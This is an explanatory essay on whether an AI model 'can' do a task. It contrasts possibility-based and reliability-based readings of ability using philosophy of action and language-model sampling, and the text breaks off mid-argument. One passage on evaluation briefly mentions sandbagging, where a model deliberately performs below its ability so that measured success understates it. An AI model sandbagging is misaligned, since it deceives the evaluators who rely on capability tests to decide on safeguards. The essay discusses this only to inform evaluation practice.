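# What It Takes for an AI Model to Count as Able to Do a Task: Physical Possibility or Success on Repeated Attempts

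## What is claimed when a model is said to be able to do something

Companies that build AI models, governments that regulate them and researchers who test them all make claims about what a model can do, such as write working software or pass a bar exam. People who agree on every test result may still disagree about whether a model "can" do a task, partly because they disagree about what "can" means. Philosophers were arguing about that word long before anyone applied it to computers.

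Suppose testers give a language model, a program that produces text, a hard programming problem, and a computer can check any proposed solution by running it against a set of tests. The model attempts the problem 1,000 times, each time with the same instructions and no memory of the other attempts. Two of the attempts produce a working program. Can the model solve the problem?

The answer matters because AI developers and regulators set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. If the problem were a step in a cyberattack, the answer could determine whether the same 1,000 results put the model over such a threshold.

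The argument that the model can solve the problem is that it did solve it. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, describes a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by a fluke. The player can then argue, "I hit the bullseye on that throw, so I was able to", and a listener who knows about the hit has to concede the point. But the concession covers only that throw and does not obviously extend to the next one, and most people who ask what a model can do are asking about its next attempt.

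The argument that the model can't solve the problem starts with an example from the linguist Nadathur, who asks whether Tara, a beginner at golf, can make a hole in one. It is physically possible, but Tara has no reliable strategy for doing it, and pure chance does not seem enough to justify saying that she is able to. Similarly, an engineer who needed the model to solve the programming problem in a single attempt would be left without a solution 499 times in 500.

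Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, argues that "can" is systematically ambiguous. His example is Maisy, who stands before a safe without knowing its ten-digit combination. In a weak sense she can open it, because she can dial any ten digits, including the correct ones. In a stronger sense, which requires more than accidental success, she cannot. The stronger sense is more natural here, but the weaker one is sometimes natural too. For example, people say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds without meaning that he can produce that exact time at will. If Schwarz is right, one person can say that a model is able to do a task and another can deny it without contradiction, and the question is which sense matters for a particular decision.

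### How a language model produces an answer

The variation behind the figure of 2 in 1,000 comes from how a language model produces text. The model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete.

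Choosing the next token usually involves chance. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over the vocabulary. The user or developer sets *T*, the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Greedy decoding removes chance by always taking the most probable token.

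A success rate of 2 in 1,000 can have a simple cause. Suppose a working program depends on three choices of approach, each between only two continuations, and at temperature 1 the model gives the right one a probability of one in eight each time. If everything else goes well, the model makes all three choices correctly once in 512 attempts, or about 2 times in 1,000. At temperature 2, the chance of choosing correctly rises to about 27% at each choice, and the overall rate rises to about 2 in 100 (less in practice, since a high temperature also makes mistakes elsewhere more likely). Under greedy decoding, the model gets the first choice wrong every time, so all 1,000 attempts fail.

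The model is the same in all three conditions. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes that temperature "does not change what the model knows". So the success rate is a property of the model together with its background conditions, meaning everything the testers set up around it, including the prompt, the sampling method and the tools.

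Part of the chance involved comes from pseudo-random numbers, which computers generate from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the output is fixed once the seed, the model, the input, the decoding method and the numerical environment are all fixed. An exact replay of either of the two successful attempts would therefore succeed every time. With the other conditions fixed, an attempt could have gone otherwise only if the seed is allowed to vary. Results can also vary for reasons outside the sampling. A shared server may compute slightly different probabilities depending on which other requests it is handling, and a web page may change between two runs. In an agent, a model set up to take actions over many steps, one different token can lead to a different search query or code edit, and the differences between the two runs can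 then grow.

Testers can also change the conditions deliberately. They can write a new prompt, which changes the text from which the model computes its probabilities but doesn't change the model. They can give the model tools, using software that treats some of the model's output as commands (to run code, for instance), carries them out and adds the results to the text. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of data, and this changes its weights, the numbers inside the model.

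It is not always clear whether a prompt or tool reveals an ability the model already had or gives it a new one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) roughly separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (direct adjustment of the model's internal activity) can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. But in an example from *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a model that can add may manage multiplication once a prompt explains and demonstrates the whole procedure in terms of additions. The prompt seems to teach the model to multiply, even though no training has taken place.

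### Ability and its neighbours

Ability differs from propensity, which is how often a model in fact does something in normal use. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference mathematically. In its model, the probability of success on a task rises steadily with capability, whereas too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. In one example, a system is offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless system errs by choosing the 1% chance and a timid one by choosing the certain $10, though either might be able to do the arithmetic. The figure of 2 in 1,000 is a frequency, and it is evidence about ability only to the extent that the attempts gave the model a chance to show that ability.

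Philosophers also distinguish general from specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with ball and racquet in hand, she has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from doing it. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one, because she is still trained. A model that writes good programs when it can run and correct its code is arguably like the player without her racquet when testers take that tool away. The comparison is imperfect because a tool may do a substantial part of the model's work, while nobody thinks the racquet does any of the serving.

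*Free will and the ability to do otherwise* (Kittle, 2015) argues that "general" can mean two things. A person may keep an ability while circumstances block its use, like Olivia, who can walk and turn door handles but is locked in an office. Or a person may be able to exercise an ability across a wide range of circumstances. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a good court still has the ability when she is at home, but its range is narrow. Likewise, a model that solves a problem under only one wording of the prompt has the ability, but with a narrow range. Kittle adds that abilities vary in strength, so it may well be most accurate to say that the model has the ability weakly. Someone deciding whether a safeguard applies would still need to know how strong the ability must be for the safeguard to apply.

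The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Alfred Mele, also distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense. Intentional ability also requires control, meaning that the agent can bring about the result by trying and does not reach it only by luck. A fair die shows a six about 167 times in 1,000, over eighty times as often as the model solves its problem, yet nobody thinks the roller controls the result. A success rate alone therefore cannot distinguish control from luck.

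How much a success rate shows depends on how it compares with blind chance. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> sequences of just twenty tokens, and a working program is usually longer than that. Many different programs might pass the tests, but random typing would still essentially never produce one. Two successes in 1,000 therefore suggest that the correct programs came almost entirely from the model's own processing. If the answer had instead been a whole number between 1 and 500, blind guessing would have averaged the same two successes, so they would be almost no evidence of ability.

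A final distinction, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965, is between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because they panic.

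A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. One method showed a model two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked it to reply 1 or 2 for the better one. Another compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each sentence. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so a wrong reply to the question was poor evidence that the model didn't know the grammar. For similar reasons, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single test result, pass or fail, does not settle whether a model has a capacity. Some of the 998 failures might be due to a misplaced bracket or an answer in the wrong format.

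However, "ideal conditions" can be interpreted too broadly. If they included a note with the combination on it, Maisy would open the safe under ideal conditions too.

### The thin and the thick reading

On the thin reading, an agent can do a task if its make-up and circumstances allow it, however unlikely success is. On the thick reading, an agent can do a task if it would tend to succeed on repeated attempts made in good faith. The model with two successes can therefore do the task on the thin reading, and could before anyone ran the test. On the thick reading it cannot, at least in single attempts under those conditions.

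The literature uses various names for the "thin" and "thick" readings. Terms for the thin reading include circumstantial, existential and simple ability, and terms for the thick reading include agentive, conditional and intentional ability. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) discusses existential and conditional analyses, while Schwarz calls his weak and strong readings "effective" and "transparent". These terms overlap but don't match exactly. For example, Schwarz counts both of his readings as agentive, because Maisy would be doing something even if she opened the safe by luck, whereas a statue that "can easily fall" from its ledge would not be doing anything by falling.

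Definitions of capability in machine learning mostly lean towards repeated success rather than bare possibility. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports an account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". These definitions tend not to specify how often a system must succeed to count as reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success. Tasks below a cut-off just above zero count as practically impossible, and tasks above a higher cut-off count as reliably solvable. A problem that the model solves 2 times in 1,000 plausibly falls between the two, in what the paper describes as the frontier of the model's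 learning.

A claim about ability can also concern either a single problem or a type of problem, and a model's ability may differ between the two. A model might solve one problem 2 times in 1,000 but solve most problems of the same type 9 times in 10. It would then have a thick ability to solve problems of that type, and at most a thin ability to solve that one.

### Whose good faith

The thick reading depends on attempts made "in good faith", which can describe either the evaluator or the model. An evaluator acts in good faith by really looking for success. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting, tools, more attempts or further training. An evaluator who uses one careless prompt, or sets a length limit that cuts every long program short, has not done that work in good faith. A model's attempt is in good faith if its output is actually directed at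 solving the problem. Whether "trying" is the right word for what a program does is debatable, but this difference in output is visible in the data.

A success rate of 2 in 1,000 can include attempts in which the model declined to write the program. If it declined 900 times, it solved the problem in 2 of the remaining 100 attempts, a rate ten times higher. If it declined 998 times, it succeeded both times it tried, although two trials are very little evidence.

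A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score, does not by itself distinguish between such cases. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that a low score may mean that the model lacks the capability, or that it failed to understand or adopt the user's goal. A low score may also result from safety training, which often suppresses a capability that the model may still have. Even when an evaluator prompts carefully and in good faith, the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on purpose. The measured success rate then understates what the model can do.

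## The thin reading: ability as physical possibility

The existential analysis of "can" is a precise version of the thin reading. The philosopher David Lewis proposed it in 1976, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed it from 1977. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. On this analysis, S can do A if and only if S does A in at least one accessible world, meaning a possible world where the relevant facts about S and its surroundings are the same as in reality. Schwarz gives the example "Hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if hydrangeas grow in some possible world with the local soil and climate.

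Context determines which facts are relevant. Mandelkern (2024) quotes Lewis's own example in *Week 1*, a handout for a seminar on ability. Lewis never learned Finnish. If the relevant facts concern only the larynx and the nervous system, Lewis can speak Finnish and an ape can't. For someone who needs an interpreter in Helsinki, Lewis's lack of training is also relevant, so he can't speak it either. The two claims are consistent because they hold different facts fixed. Similarly, a model whose search tool is switched off can look up today's weather relative to its weights alone, but not relative to its weights and current tools.

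Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that the Finnish example doesn't fit the theory if "compatible with the facts" means logically compatible. It would be astonishing, but not contradictory, for someone to speak Finnish without having learned it, or for an ape to speak it with an ape's larynx. A natural reply is to include the laws of nature among the facts. That probably rules out the ape, but not the person who never learned Finnish, because no law of nature prevents him from making a series of sounds that happens to be good Finnish.

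Kratzer later added a ranking of possible worlds to handle remarks like "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children". The speaker is physically able to come, but does not come in any of the worlds that best meet their obligations. A chatbot's "I can't help with that" is arguably the same kind of remark. The thin reading leaves out this ranking, so ability depends only on what the facts allow.

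### The case for the thin reading

The analysis is simple and covers much more than ability. Schwarz points out that one rule accounts for what a person can do, what steel can withstand and what a guest can do with the host's permission. A separate theory of ability would have to explain why English uses "can" for all of these. The analysis also covers "must". S must do A if S does A in every accessible world, so "I must sneeze" means that I cannot avoid sneezing. Another advantage is that nobody has to decide whether an AI model is an agent or whether it tries.

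The analysis also explains why doing something seems to show that one can do it. The facts held fixed are true in the actual world, so the actual world is always accessible. If S actually does A, then S does A in an accessible world, so S can do A. This is why it is hard to argue with the darts player who says "I hit it, so I was able to".

Finally, some harms are serious enough that a single occurrence matters. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who defend a more demanding account of what models can do, accept that people may be concerned if there is any situation in which a model does something like produce hate speech. Similarly, a chatbot that reveals a confidential customer record in only one conversation in a million would still leak about ten records a day if it had ten million conversations a day.

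### What a language model can do on this reading

A model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities using the exponential function, which is always positive. Every token in the vocabulary therefore has some chance of coming next, however low its score. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. With ordinary sampling, a model can therefore output any text that can be built from its vocabulary and fits within its length limit, so in this thin sense even a small model trained only on recipes can write a working cyberattack.

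There are exceptions. Greedy decoding gives every token but one a probability of zero, some other methods keep only the highest-scoring tokens, and a computer may round a very small probability down to zero. But these zeros come mostly from the sampling method, and a speaker who holds only the model's weights fixed can ignore them.

Harding and Sharadin show what is wrong with this result by imagining a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal probability for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability that it produces a given 100-token answer is (1/50,000)<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>470</sup>. If a trillion computers had each generated a trillion such answers every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them was right would be about 1 in 10<sup>428</sup>. Even if 10<sup>100</sup> different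 texts were acceptable, each attempt would still have only a 1 in 10<sup>370</sup> chance of success.

If we assume for simplicity that only one program worked and that it was 100 tokens long, the model that solved its programming problem 2 times in 1,000 must have given the correct tokens a probability of about 94% each (as a geometric average), whereas UNIFORM gives each of them 0.002%. On the thin reading, there is no difference in ability between the two, since both can solve the problem.

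UNIFORM has some chance of matching any answer that any language model gives. On the thin reading, it can therefore do everything the best model can do, and a buyer or regulator would learn nothing from being told that a model "can" write a phishing email. Harding and Sharadin conclude that UNIFORM's capabilities are of no interest and that very few ability claims are true of it, because having an ability requires some reliability. They accept that "can" has a reading on which one success proves ability, but deny that people mean this when they evaluate models.

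A defender of the thin reading could reply that the claims about UNIFORM are true but too trivial to state. Schwarz similarly says that the sense in which Maisy can open the safe is hard to notice because everyone takes it for granted that she can turn a dial. I think the comparison helps Harding and Sharadin. Maisy can already dial whatever digits she chooses, so she will open the safe if someone tells her the combination. UNIFORM's chance of producing the correct answer stays at 1 in 10<sup>470</sup> even if someone puts that answer in its prompt.

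Another possible defence is that a model isn't an agent, and that for things that aren't agents, "can" means only bare possibility. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, agrees about some cases. "This black hole is able to absorb that galaxy" seems to mean only that physics and the structure of the two objects allow it. But suppose that a lift's cable has a 30% chance of snapping under a load of 3,000 pounds. It is certainly possible for the lift to carry that load, but Mandelkern's intuition is that there is only a 70% probability that it "is able to carry three thousand pounds". He suggests that the sentence is about what happens if someone tries to use the lift that way. Since people give language models tasks, models seem more like the lift than the black hole.

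Even for harms where one occurrence is enough, bare possibility is too weak a test. UNIFORM could print a confidential 100-token customer record, but no company would need a safeguard against that leak. The chatbot is a concern because its leak rate, multiplied by the number of conversations, comes to ten leaks a day.

### Kenny's two objections

In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, Kenny (1976) argued that ability does not follow the same rules as possibility. Those rules come from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, where ◇A means "it is possible that A". If "S can" is a kind of ◇, the laws that hold for ◇ should also hold for ability.

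One such law is A → ◇A, which means that whatever happens is possible. For ability, it becomes the claim that whatever S does, S can do. Kenny's counterexample is a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime but can't repeat it, because he does not have the ability. If Kenny is right, the player hits the bullseye without being able to, and the law fails for ability.

Kenny gives two more examples of the same kind. Pope Pius XII used to address American servicemen in English by reciting from memory a speech that someone else had written, though he could not speak English in the normal sense. A model that reproduces a solution from its training data is doing something similar. Kenny also says that he can't spell "seize", because he only guesses the order of the vowels, even though he gets it right half the time.

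Kenny allows that a single performance can be enough to show ability when the task is too difficult to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. Writing a long program that works is probably closer to this than to hitting a bullseye. Mandelkern objects that the darts example conflates general and specific ability, and argues that a hit does show the specific ability to hit the bullseye on that throw.

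Someone who accepts Kenny's verdict could keep the possible-worlds analysis and give up the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law does not hold in K, the weakest standard modal logic. The drawback, as Mandelkern observes, is that the law can fail only if the speaker holds fixed something false, since otherwise the actual world is accessible.

Kenny's other objection concerns the law ◇(A or B) → (◇A or ◇B), meaning that if it is possible that one of two things happens, then the first is possible or the second is. Suppose S has a shuffled pack of cards, face down.

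1. S can, on request, pick a card that is either red or black, because every card is one or the other.
2. On the existential analysis, there is therefore an accessible world where S picks a card that is red or black.
3. In that world the card has a particular colour. If it is red, S picks a red card in an accessible world, so S can pick a red card. If it is black, S can pick a black card.
4. But S can't pick a red card on request, and can't pick a black card on request either.

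This objection is more serious, because the law holds even in K. The argument doesn't depend on which facts are relevant, so choosing different ones doesn't help. Ordinary possibility does obey the law. If a dart might hit the board, then it might hit the top half or it might hit the bottom half. Kenny concluded that, if possibility is understood in terms of possible worlds, "ability is not any kind of possibility".

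A language model is in the same position as S when it answers a yes-or-no question on which it has no information. It can reliably give either answer, so on the thin reading it can give the correct one. The same is true of each question in a test where it would score about 50%.

The defender can say that step 4 is false on one reading. Mandelkern accepts that this reading exists, since some particular card in the pack is red and nothing prevents S from picking it. But S doesn't know which card is red, so this doesn't help when someone asks for a red one.

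### Can the analysis be repaired?

The smallest repair is to hold more facts fixed, so that fewer worlds are accessible. In Mandelkern's example, Susie hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws, essentially at random. If only her build and surroundings are held fixed, "Susie can hit the bullseye" is true. To make it false, the speaker would have to hold enough facts fixed to exclude every world where she hits it. But then "Susie can't hit the bullseye" would be true, which seems wrong to say before the throw, when she might still hit it.

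With a language model, the obvious extra fact is the random seed. Fixing the seed leaves only one possible output, so "can" then means the same as "does", and the model can solve the programming problem only on the two of the 1,000 attempts where it does solve it.

Schwarz raises a different problem. Maisy can dial the ten digits that happen to be the combination, so she dials them in some accessible worlds, and the safe opens in all of those. It is hard to see how she could be able to dial the digits but unable to open the safe. Schwarz therefore keeps the same accessible worlds but restricts what counts as doing the act, so that opening the safe by accident doesn't count in the usual sense of "can".

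This gives the right answer for Maisy and for the hopeless darts player, but it would be hard to apply to a model. On Schwarz's account, an act is non-accidental if success is under the agent's control and the agent's decision gives it good reason to believe that it will succeed. An evaluator would first have to work out what a model's decisions and reasons for belief are. The account also doesn't require reliability. Schwarz accepts that if a time traveller tells a novice that her next throw will hit the bullseye, she can hit it on that throw, even though she is no better at darts than before.

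The logician Mark Brown proposed a larger change in 1988, which Mandelkern (2024) sets out in *Week 2*. Brown replaces single worlds with sets of worlds, one for each action open to S. Each set contains all the ways things could turn out if S took that action. S can do A if and only if S does A in every world of at least one set, which means that some action open to S would guarantee A. In symbols, "S can do A" becomes ◇□A, where □ means "necessarily".

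Brown's analysis answers both of Kenny's objections. The darts player may hit the bullseye, but no throw open to him guarantees it, so success doesn't imply ability. Drawing a card guarantees that it will be red or black, but no draw guarantees a particular color. Kenny's examples therefore show only that "can" is more complicated than a single ◇, and possible worlds can still be used to analyze it.

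Brown's analysis is too strong because it requires a guarantee of success. A good darts player often hits the bullseye, but nothing she does guarantees a hit, so on this analysis she can't hit it. In Mandelkern's example, someone is about to draw a card and wins if it is a club. No draw guarantees a club, yet it seems wrong for that person to say "I can't win".

With ordinary sampling, a language model gives every wrong answer some probability, so no prompt guarantees a right one. On this analysis, even the best model available can't add two and two. Because the analysis gives hardly any model any ability, it can't be used to distinguish a good model from UNIFORM, and neither can the existential analysis, which gave every model every ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions recent versions that require success in enough nearby worlds rather than all of them. A natural way to specify "enough"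 is with a probability.

The philosopher Malte Willer, whom Mandelkern quotes, suggests that being able to do something means having "a good chance at succeeding" if one tries. If a good chance means at least 90%, UNIFORM lacks almost every ability. The hopeless darts player is unable to hit the bullseye even on the throw that hits it, so Kenny's first law fails. The second law fails too, because S has a 100% chance of picking a card that is red or black but only a 50% chance of picking each color. A player who hits the bullseye 19 times in 20 counts as able to hit it, although she isn't guaranteed to.

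However, no single threshold gives all the verdicts that people seem to want. The threshold must be above 50% if S can't pick a red card on request, but 25% or lower if the person who needs a club can win. One solution is to use two cut-offs, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* does, and to say neither "can" nor "can't" for success rates between them. That seems right for a rate of 2 in 1,000, though it leaves open where the upper cut-off should be.

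We can also ask how probable it is that an ability claim is true. Mandelkern asks for the chance that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm, and says the obvious answer is 0.1%. The existential analysis implies an answer close to 100%, because a hit is almost certainly compatible with the facts about her, while a 90% threshold implies an answer of zero. This counts against both views, though not conclusively, because the evidence is Mandelkern's own intuition and some informal polling.

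The figure of 0.1% is Susie's chance of hitting the bullseye if she throws. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that she will throw. Her chance of hitting the bullseye at 3 pm then falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%. Ability depends on how often she succeeds when she tries, and the existential analysis leaves out attempts.

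## The thick reading: ability as success when the agent tries and keeps trying

The simplest definition of ability that includes attempts is the conditional analysis, on which S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. The idea comes from debates about free will. In 1748, David Hume defined liberty as a power to move if we choose to move and to stay at rest if we choose to. As Jaster explains in *Agents’ Abilities* (2020), G. E. Moore used a similar conditional in 1912 to argue that people can have the ability to act otherwise even if prior causes determine everything they do.

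Philosophers usually decide what S would do by considering the possible world where S tries to do A and everything else is as similar as possible to the actual world. The conditional is true if S does A in that world. This is more demanding than the existential analysis, which accepts success in any accessible world, even if S succeeds by luck. Susie, who hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws, certainly can hit it on the existential analysis, but may not be able to on the conditional analysis. It is far from certain that she would hit it if she tried.

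The conditional analysis runs into trouble when someone tries and fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried, so the relevant world is the actual one, where she missed. It follows from the analysis that she couldn't make the putt. But she is a good golfer and the putt was easy, so presumably she could.

A defender can reply that she lacked the specific ability to make that putt and kept the general ability to make putts like it. That may be right, but then the analysis covers only single occasions. It implies that the model with 2 successes in 1,000 attempts could solve its programming problem on those two attempts and couldn't on the other 998. An engineer deciding whether to use the model already knows which attempts succeeded and wants to know how the model would do on new ones.

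### From one try to many

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, counts a person as able to do a task exactly when, "were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed". This definition allows for the golfer's miss. Estlund is writing about whether a theory of justice can require more unselfishness than people will ever bring themselves to show.

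The words "tend to" allow a golfer who usually makes easy putts to miss one and still count as able to make them. They also mean that a lucky success doesn't establish ability. As Estlund puts it, "Actuality proves possibility, but not ability." It is possible to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack in a single draw, but nobody has the ability to do it, because even a determined person would usually draw something else.

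The words "not give up" separate a lack of ability from a lack of persistence. A person who stops halfway through a long walk may well have been able to finish it. But most people are unable to stay awake for four days, because they would fall asleep even if they never stopped trying.

The number of attempts a person gets makes a large difference. Someone who reshuffles the pack and draws again until the jack of hearts appears has a 64% chance of drawing it within 52 draws and a 95% chance within 155. She tends to fail on the first draw but succeed eventually, though neither she nor the pack has changed. Estlund's formula therefore gives a definite answer only if we specify whether the task is to succeed on one attempt or at some point in a series.

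Jaster replaces the tendency with a proportion of successes. On a simplified version of this view, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if the agent does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to do it. If the golfer would make 95 of every 100 such putts, she can still have the ability to make them even though she missed this one.

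Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the track record, the proportion of actual attempts that succeeded. The track record is only evidence of the modal success rate. If the model's 1,000 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, two successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.02% to 0.7% (a 95% confidence interval). Another 1,000 attempts might easily contain four successes or none, without any change in what the model can do.

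As on the existential analysis, context determines which situations are relevant. For a language model, this means deciding which prompts, tools and sampling methods to include. Context also determines how high the proportion must be. This flexibility suits ordinary speech, but anyone writing a rule about what models can do would have to choose a minimum proportion.

Abilities also come in degrees, and Jaster separates reliability (*R*), which is how often S does A, from achievement (*Q*), which is how well S does it. The overall degree of ability is *mR* + *nQ*, where the weights *m* and *n* depend on what matters in the context. Suppose a steady model writes a working program in 90% of attempts, but those programs score only 0.5 out of 1 for quality. An erratic model writes one in only 50% of attempts, but those programs score 1. If failures count as zero, average quality is 0.45 for the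 steady model and 0.5 for the erratic one. The steady model is much better if only reliability matters, and the erratic one is slightly better if only average quality matters.

Malte Willer suggests that ability is a good chance of success if one tries. This is close to Jaster's view, but Willer's applies most naturally to a single occasion. On this view, the golfer could make the putt because she had a good chance of making it, even though bad luck made her miss.

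Even Schwarz, who analyses ability as a kind of possibility, has had doubts about leaving probability out. In *Ability, control, and chance* (2021), Schwarz imagines a program that outputs random symbols and asks whether it can translate *War and Peace* from Russian into English. Similarly, quantum mechanics gives a person who jumps a non-zero chance of rising 30 metres and a non-zero chance of not leaving the ground, yet nobody concludes that people can't jump 10 centimetres. Requiring a good chance of success gives the natural verdict in all these cases. Schwarz also considers ignoring worlds that contain remarkable, very improbable events. But then the program can produce a particular string of gibberish but not an equally improbable translation, and Schwarz does not find this result clearly better.

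### Succeeding by trying something else

Sometimes the way to do A is to try to do something else. Mandelkern describes a lift in which someone has crossed the wires for the second and third floors, so that each button takes passengers to the other floor. If Susie tries to go to the second floor, she will arrive at the third. But she can get to the second floor by trying to go to the third. In another example, David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tries to, he will think about his breathing and it won't be normal.

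To deal with such cases, Mandelkern and colleagues propose the act conditional analysis. S can do A if and only if there is some practically available action such that, if S tries to do that action, S does A. David can breathe normally because he will if he plays the piano for five minutes. Similarly, a language model may fail when asked for a finished program but succeed when asked for a plan and then a program.

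The difficulty is deciding which actions are practically available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that availability is itself a notion of ability, so the analysis is incomplete as a theory of what ability is. The verdicts also depend on which actions count as available. If typing out one particular correct program counts, then any model that can produce a given text on request can solve the programming problem, even if it has no way of finding the solution, and the thick reading becomes very similar to the thin one.

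### A safe with a four-digit code

Suppose Rosa wants to open a safe but doesn't know its four-digit code, and all 10,000 possible codes are equally likely. If she tries one code, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the safe. If she starts at 0000 and works through the codes without giving up, she is certain to open it, on average after about 5,000 tries. Can Rosa open the safe?

Her chance of success depends on how many tries the lock allows. The table gives that chance if she works through the codes in order, and if she guesses at random each time.

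| Tries allowed | Codes in order | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 100% | 95% |

Random guessing takes longer because Rosa will sometimes repeat a code that has already failed. A language model with no memory of its earlier attempts can also repeat ones that failed.

If the lock shuts down after three wrong codes, Rosa's chance is 0.03% however determined she is. She then can't open the safe on Estlund's definition, or on Jaster's or Willer's if we consider only situations with the same lock. If the lock allows unlimited tries and she has a free day, she can open it on all three definitions. She can also open it in Schwarz's stronger sense, which requires knowing what to do, because she knows that working through the codes will succeed.

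The time and money each try takes also matter. At five seconds per code, Rosa needs at most 14 hours. If each wrong code blocks the lock for a day, she may need 27 years. Maisy's safe has a ten-digit code, so the same method at five seconds per code could take almost 1,600 years. Maisy would succeed if she kept trying and lived long enough. Estlund's formula assumes unlimited persistence, and for most purposes we need to add a limit on time or money. If each try costs £1 and Rosa has £1,000, she has a 10% chance of opening her safe. If she has £10,000 and the safe contains £500, she can open it, but doing so isn't worth the money.

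Persistence also helps only if Rosa can recognise success. With an ordinary safe this is easy, because the door opens. But suppose she has to post a single code to the owner, who will try it the next day. She could write out all 10,000 codes at home, including the correct one, but she wouldn't know which to send, so her chance would still be 1 in 10,000.

The programming problem is more like the ordinary safe, because a computer can test each program. But if the tests are unreliable, some of the benefit disappears. Suppose they accept every correct program and also 1% of incorrect ones. Of the model's 1,000 programs, they will accept the 2 that work and about 10 that don't, so an engineer who picks an accepted program at random has about a 1 in 6 chance of getting one that works. If there are no tests, the engineer is no better off with 1,000 programs than with one.

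The act conditional analysis gives different answers depending on how we divide up Rosa's actions. If entering a code counts as a single action, whichever code it is, the chance that she can open the safe in one try is 1 in 10,000. If entering each code counts as a separate action, the chance is 100%, because one of the codes will open it. Mandelkern finds both readings natural in similar cases. Louise can afford one ticket in a lottery with a thousand numbers, and the chance that she can win seems to be either 1 in 1,000 or 100%. Jim faces ten buttons, one of which turns on an autopilot, and the chance that he can turn it on seems to be either 10% or 100%.

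An anonymous reviewer of Mandelkern's paper pointed out that the analysis also allows readings that nobody seems to have. If Jim's actions are pressing one or two, pressing three or four and so on, there is a 50% chance that he can turn on the autopilot. If we group Rosa's codes by their first two digits, there is a 1% chance that she can open the safe. Mandelkern suggests that people divide actions either as finely or as coarsely as possible, but admits that this constraint is vague. The fine division is little use to someone who needs the safe open, because Rosa then counts as able to open it even if she has only one try and no information.

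### Mandelkern's argument from chance

The views of Estlund, Jaster and Willer imply that someone who rarely succeeds at a task is usually unable to do it. Mandelkern argues in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that this is a mistake, at least for specific abilities. The argument relies on what people say about the probability that someone can do something.

The chance that Susie can hit the bullseye seems to be 0.1%, the same as her chance of hitting it if she throws. Mandelkern finds that the two chances also match for Ginger, a basketball player who makes 10% of her free throws, and for Ludwig, who has a 20% chance of playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata without a mistake if he tries at an audition.

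These answers can differ from the chance that the person will do the task. If a coach is choosing which of five players should take a free throw, and Ginger has a 20% chance of being chosen, there is only a 2% chance that she will make the shot, but the chance that she can make it still seems to be 10%. Speakers of Hindi and French gave the same pair of answers about a past game, in sentences whose grammar distinguishes "was able to" from "did".

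Mandelkern uses these judgments to argue that success entails ability, meaning that anyone who tries to do A and succeeds was able to do A on that occasion.

1. If one claim entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first.
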